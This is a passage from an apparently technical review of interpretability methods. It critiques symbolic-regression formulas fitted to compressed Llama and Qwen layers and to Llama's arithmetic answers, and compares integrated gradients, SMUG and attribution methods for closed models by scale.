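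Results for single layers also contradict the second claim. In the model's second layer, PCA alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982. The ranking excluded this layer from the main test. Compression may well cause most of the increase in perplexity in the layers that Tan and colleagues chose, but not throughout the model.

The formulas can raise perplexity less than the original MLP does on the same compressed input. This appears to be because the MLP was trained on complete inputs, while the search fitted the formulas to recorded outputs using only the 32 numbers and could partly allow for the missing information. If so, the formulas work better as replacements because they differ from the MLP, which makes perplexity a poor measure of how faithfully they describe it.

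Tan and colleagues also state that the versions with one to seven replaced layers lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among similar models. Their figures support this only up to four layers. With five replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second, while Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. The comparison is also approximate because perplexities are not strictly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently.

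The experiment tests formulas more as a way to speed up a model than as explanations. Each of the 32 variables is a weighted mixture of 1,536 coordinates, so a reader would have to interpret the mixtures before understanding the formulas.

### Odd terms in a model's arithmetic

In a second test, Tan and colleagues avoided embeddings by treating a whole language model as a function of numbers. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit and count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. PySR then searched for formulas that reproduced its answers. For multiplication, it selected

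x₁ · (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

instead of x₀x₁. Tan and colleagues read such extra terms as systematic errors of the model. The correct formula was also on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's selection rule preferred another.

A hand calculation suggests that the extra term reflects the search more than it reflects Llama. With the printed constants, the fraction has a size between about 290 and 1,740 when x₀ is 132, 223, 842 or 933, because 31.3 sin x₀ almost equals 1.66 at those values. At every other three-digit value, its size is below 4. For 132 × 500, the formula gives about −264,000 instead of 66,000, and Llama is unlikely to make an error this large whenever one of the numbers is 132.

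The sine appears because of the search settings. PySR could use only addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials, and Tan and colleagues allowed sines only of a single variable or constant. The search therefore could not adjust the wave's period, which is 2π in x₀ and has no obvious connection with decimal digits. These operations also give no short formula for a mistake in carrying a digit. A few wrong answers at particular numbers could have led the search to a term with spikes near those numbers.

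Two checks would help show whether the terms come from the model or from the search. One is to ask Llama for products involving 132 and the other three numbers. The other is to run PySR on correct products with a few random errors added. If similar terms appear, the original terms are not evidence of a systematic error.

The other formulas need similar caution. The printed temperature formula gives about 32 °F for 30 °C instead of 86 °F, so it probably contains a misprint. The counting formula leaves out the last two digits, perhaps because the model doesn't use them or because the search failed to fit them. There are only 64 possible strings, so a complete table of the model's answers would show whether it uses those digits, and would be more exact than any formula.

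Both language-model tests fitted formulas to outputs without matching gradients. Gradient matching could not have worked on the arithmetic prompts as written, because a model that reads "132" as text has no derivative with respect to the number 132.

### Selecting first, then describing

A researcher could combine the two families of methods on a large model. IG takes little enough compute to score thousands of components, while formulas are practical for a few variables. The researcher could use EAP-IG to select the components that matter for one task, find the few directions in their inputs that affect the result, and search for a formula over only those directions. SMUG already follows this order for images, using IG to select neurons and then a solver to select pixels.

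Such a procedure might improve on SymTorch's use of PCA, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the output depends on them. PCA would keep a direction with a variance of 100 and no effect on the next token, but may discard one with a variance of 1 and a large effect. Gradients can identify the direction with the large effect. Bigoni and colleagues already use gradients to reduce the number of variables in slow simulations. A direct test would replace PCA with gradient-chosen directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, keep the numbers of directions at 32 and 8, and compare the perplexities.

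None of the studies cited here has run that test, or has used IG to select parts of a language model and then fitted formulas to them. Tan and colleagues selected the layers that affected perplexity least, whereas an explanation needs the layers that matter most. A high-scoring selection can also omit part of the calculation, as SMUG's does by ignoring neurons that lower the output, and a formula fitted to the remaining part would not reveal the omission.

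The next table gives the largest network for each method in the studies cited here.

| Method | Largest network | What the method explained |
|---|---|---|
| IG on inputs | Language models with 8 billion parameters | Scores for tokens or sentences |
| IG on internal components | Pythia-160M, among studies with a stated size | Rankings of components |
| SMUG | Inception-v1, an image classifier | Patches that keep selected first-layer neurons active |
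| Proved sufficient subsets | Image classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs | Pixels that fix the class within a radius |
| Gradient matching | Classifiers with about a million weights | Formulas with at most 16 inputs |
| Formulas fitted to outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B | Compressed single layers and simple arithmetic |

The first row may understate what is possible. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* also evaluated attributions on Llama-3.1-70B, with the weights stored at reduced precision to fit on one 80 GB processor. The paper's main comparison with IG covers the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

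For closed models, access is a bigger obstacle than compute. A company that keeps its weights private can compute gradients itself, but outsiders usually receive only text and sometimes token probabilities, so they cannot run IG, EAP-IG, SMUG or gradient matching. They also cannot estimate a gradient by slightly changing the input embeddings, because the service accepts only tokens.

Users of a closed model can still change the prompt and observe the answer. Sentence replacement works whenever a service returns probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate to attribute answers to sentences without access to the weights. It checks an explanation by giving the model only the selected sentences, and then the prompt without them. The second check is weak when the model's training data covered the subject,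 because the model can then produce a plausible answer without those sentences. SymTorch's arithmetic test would also work on a closed model, since it needed only prompts and answers.
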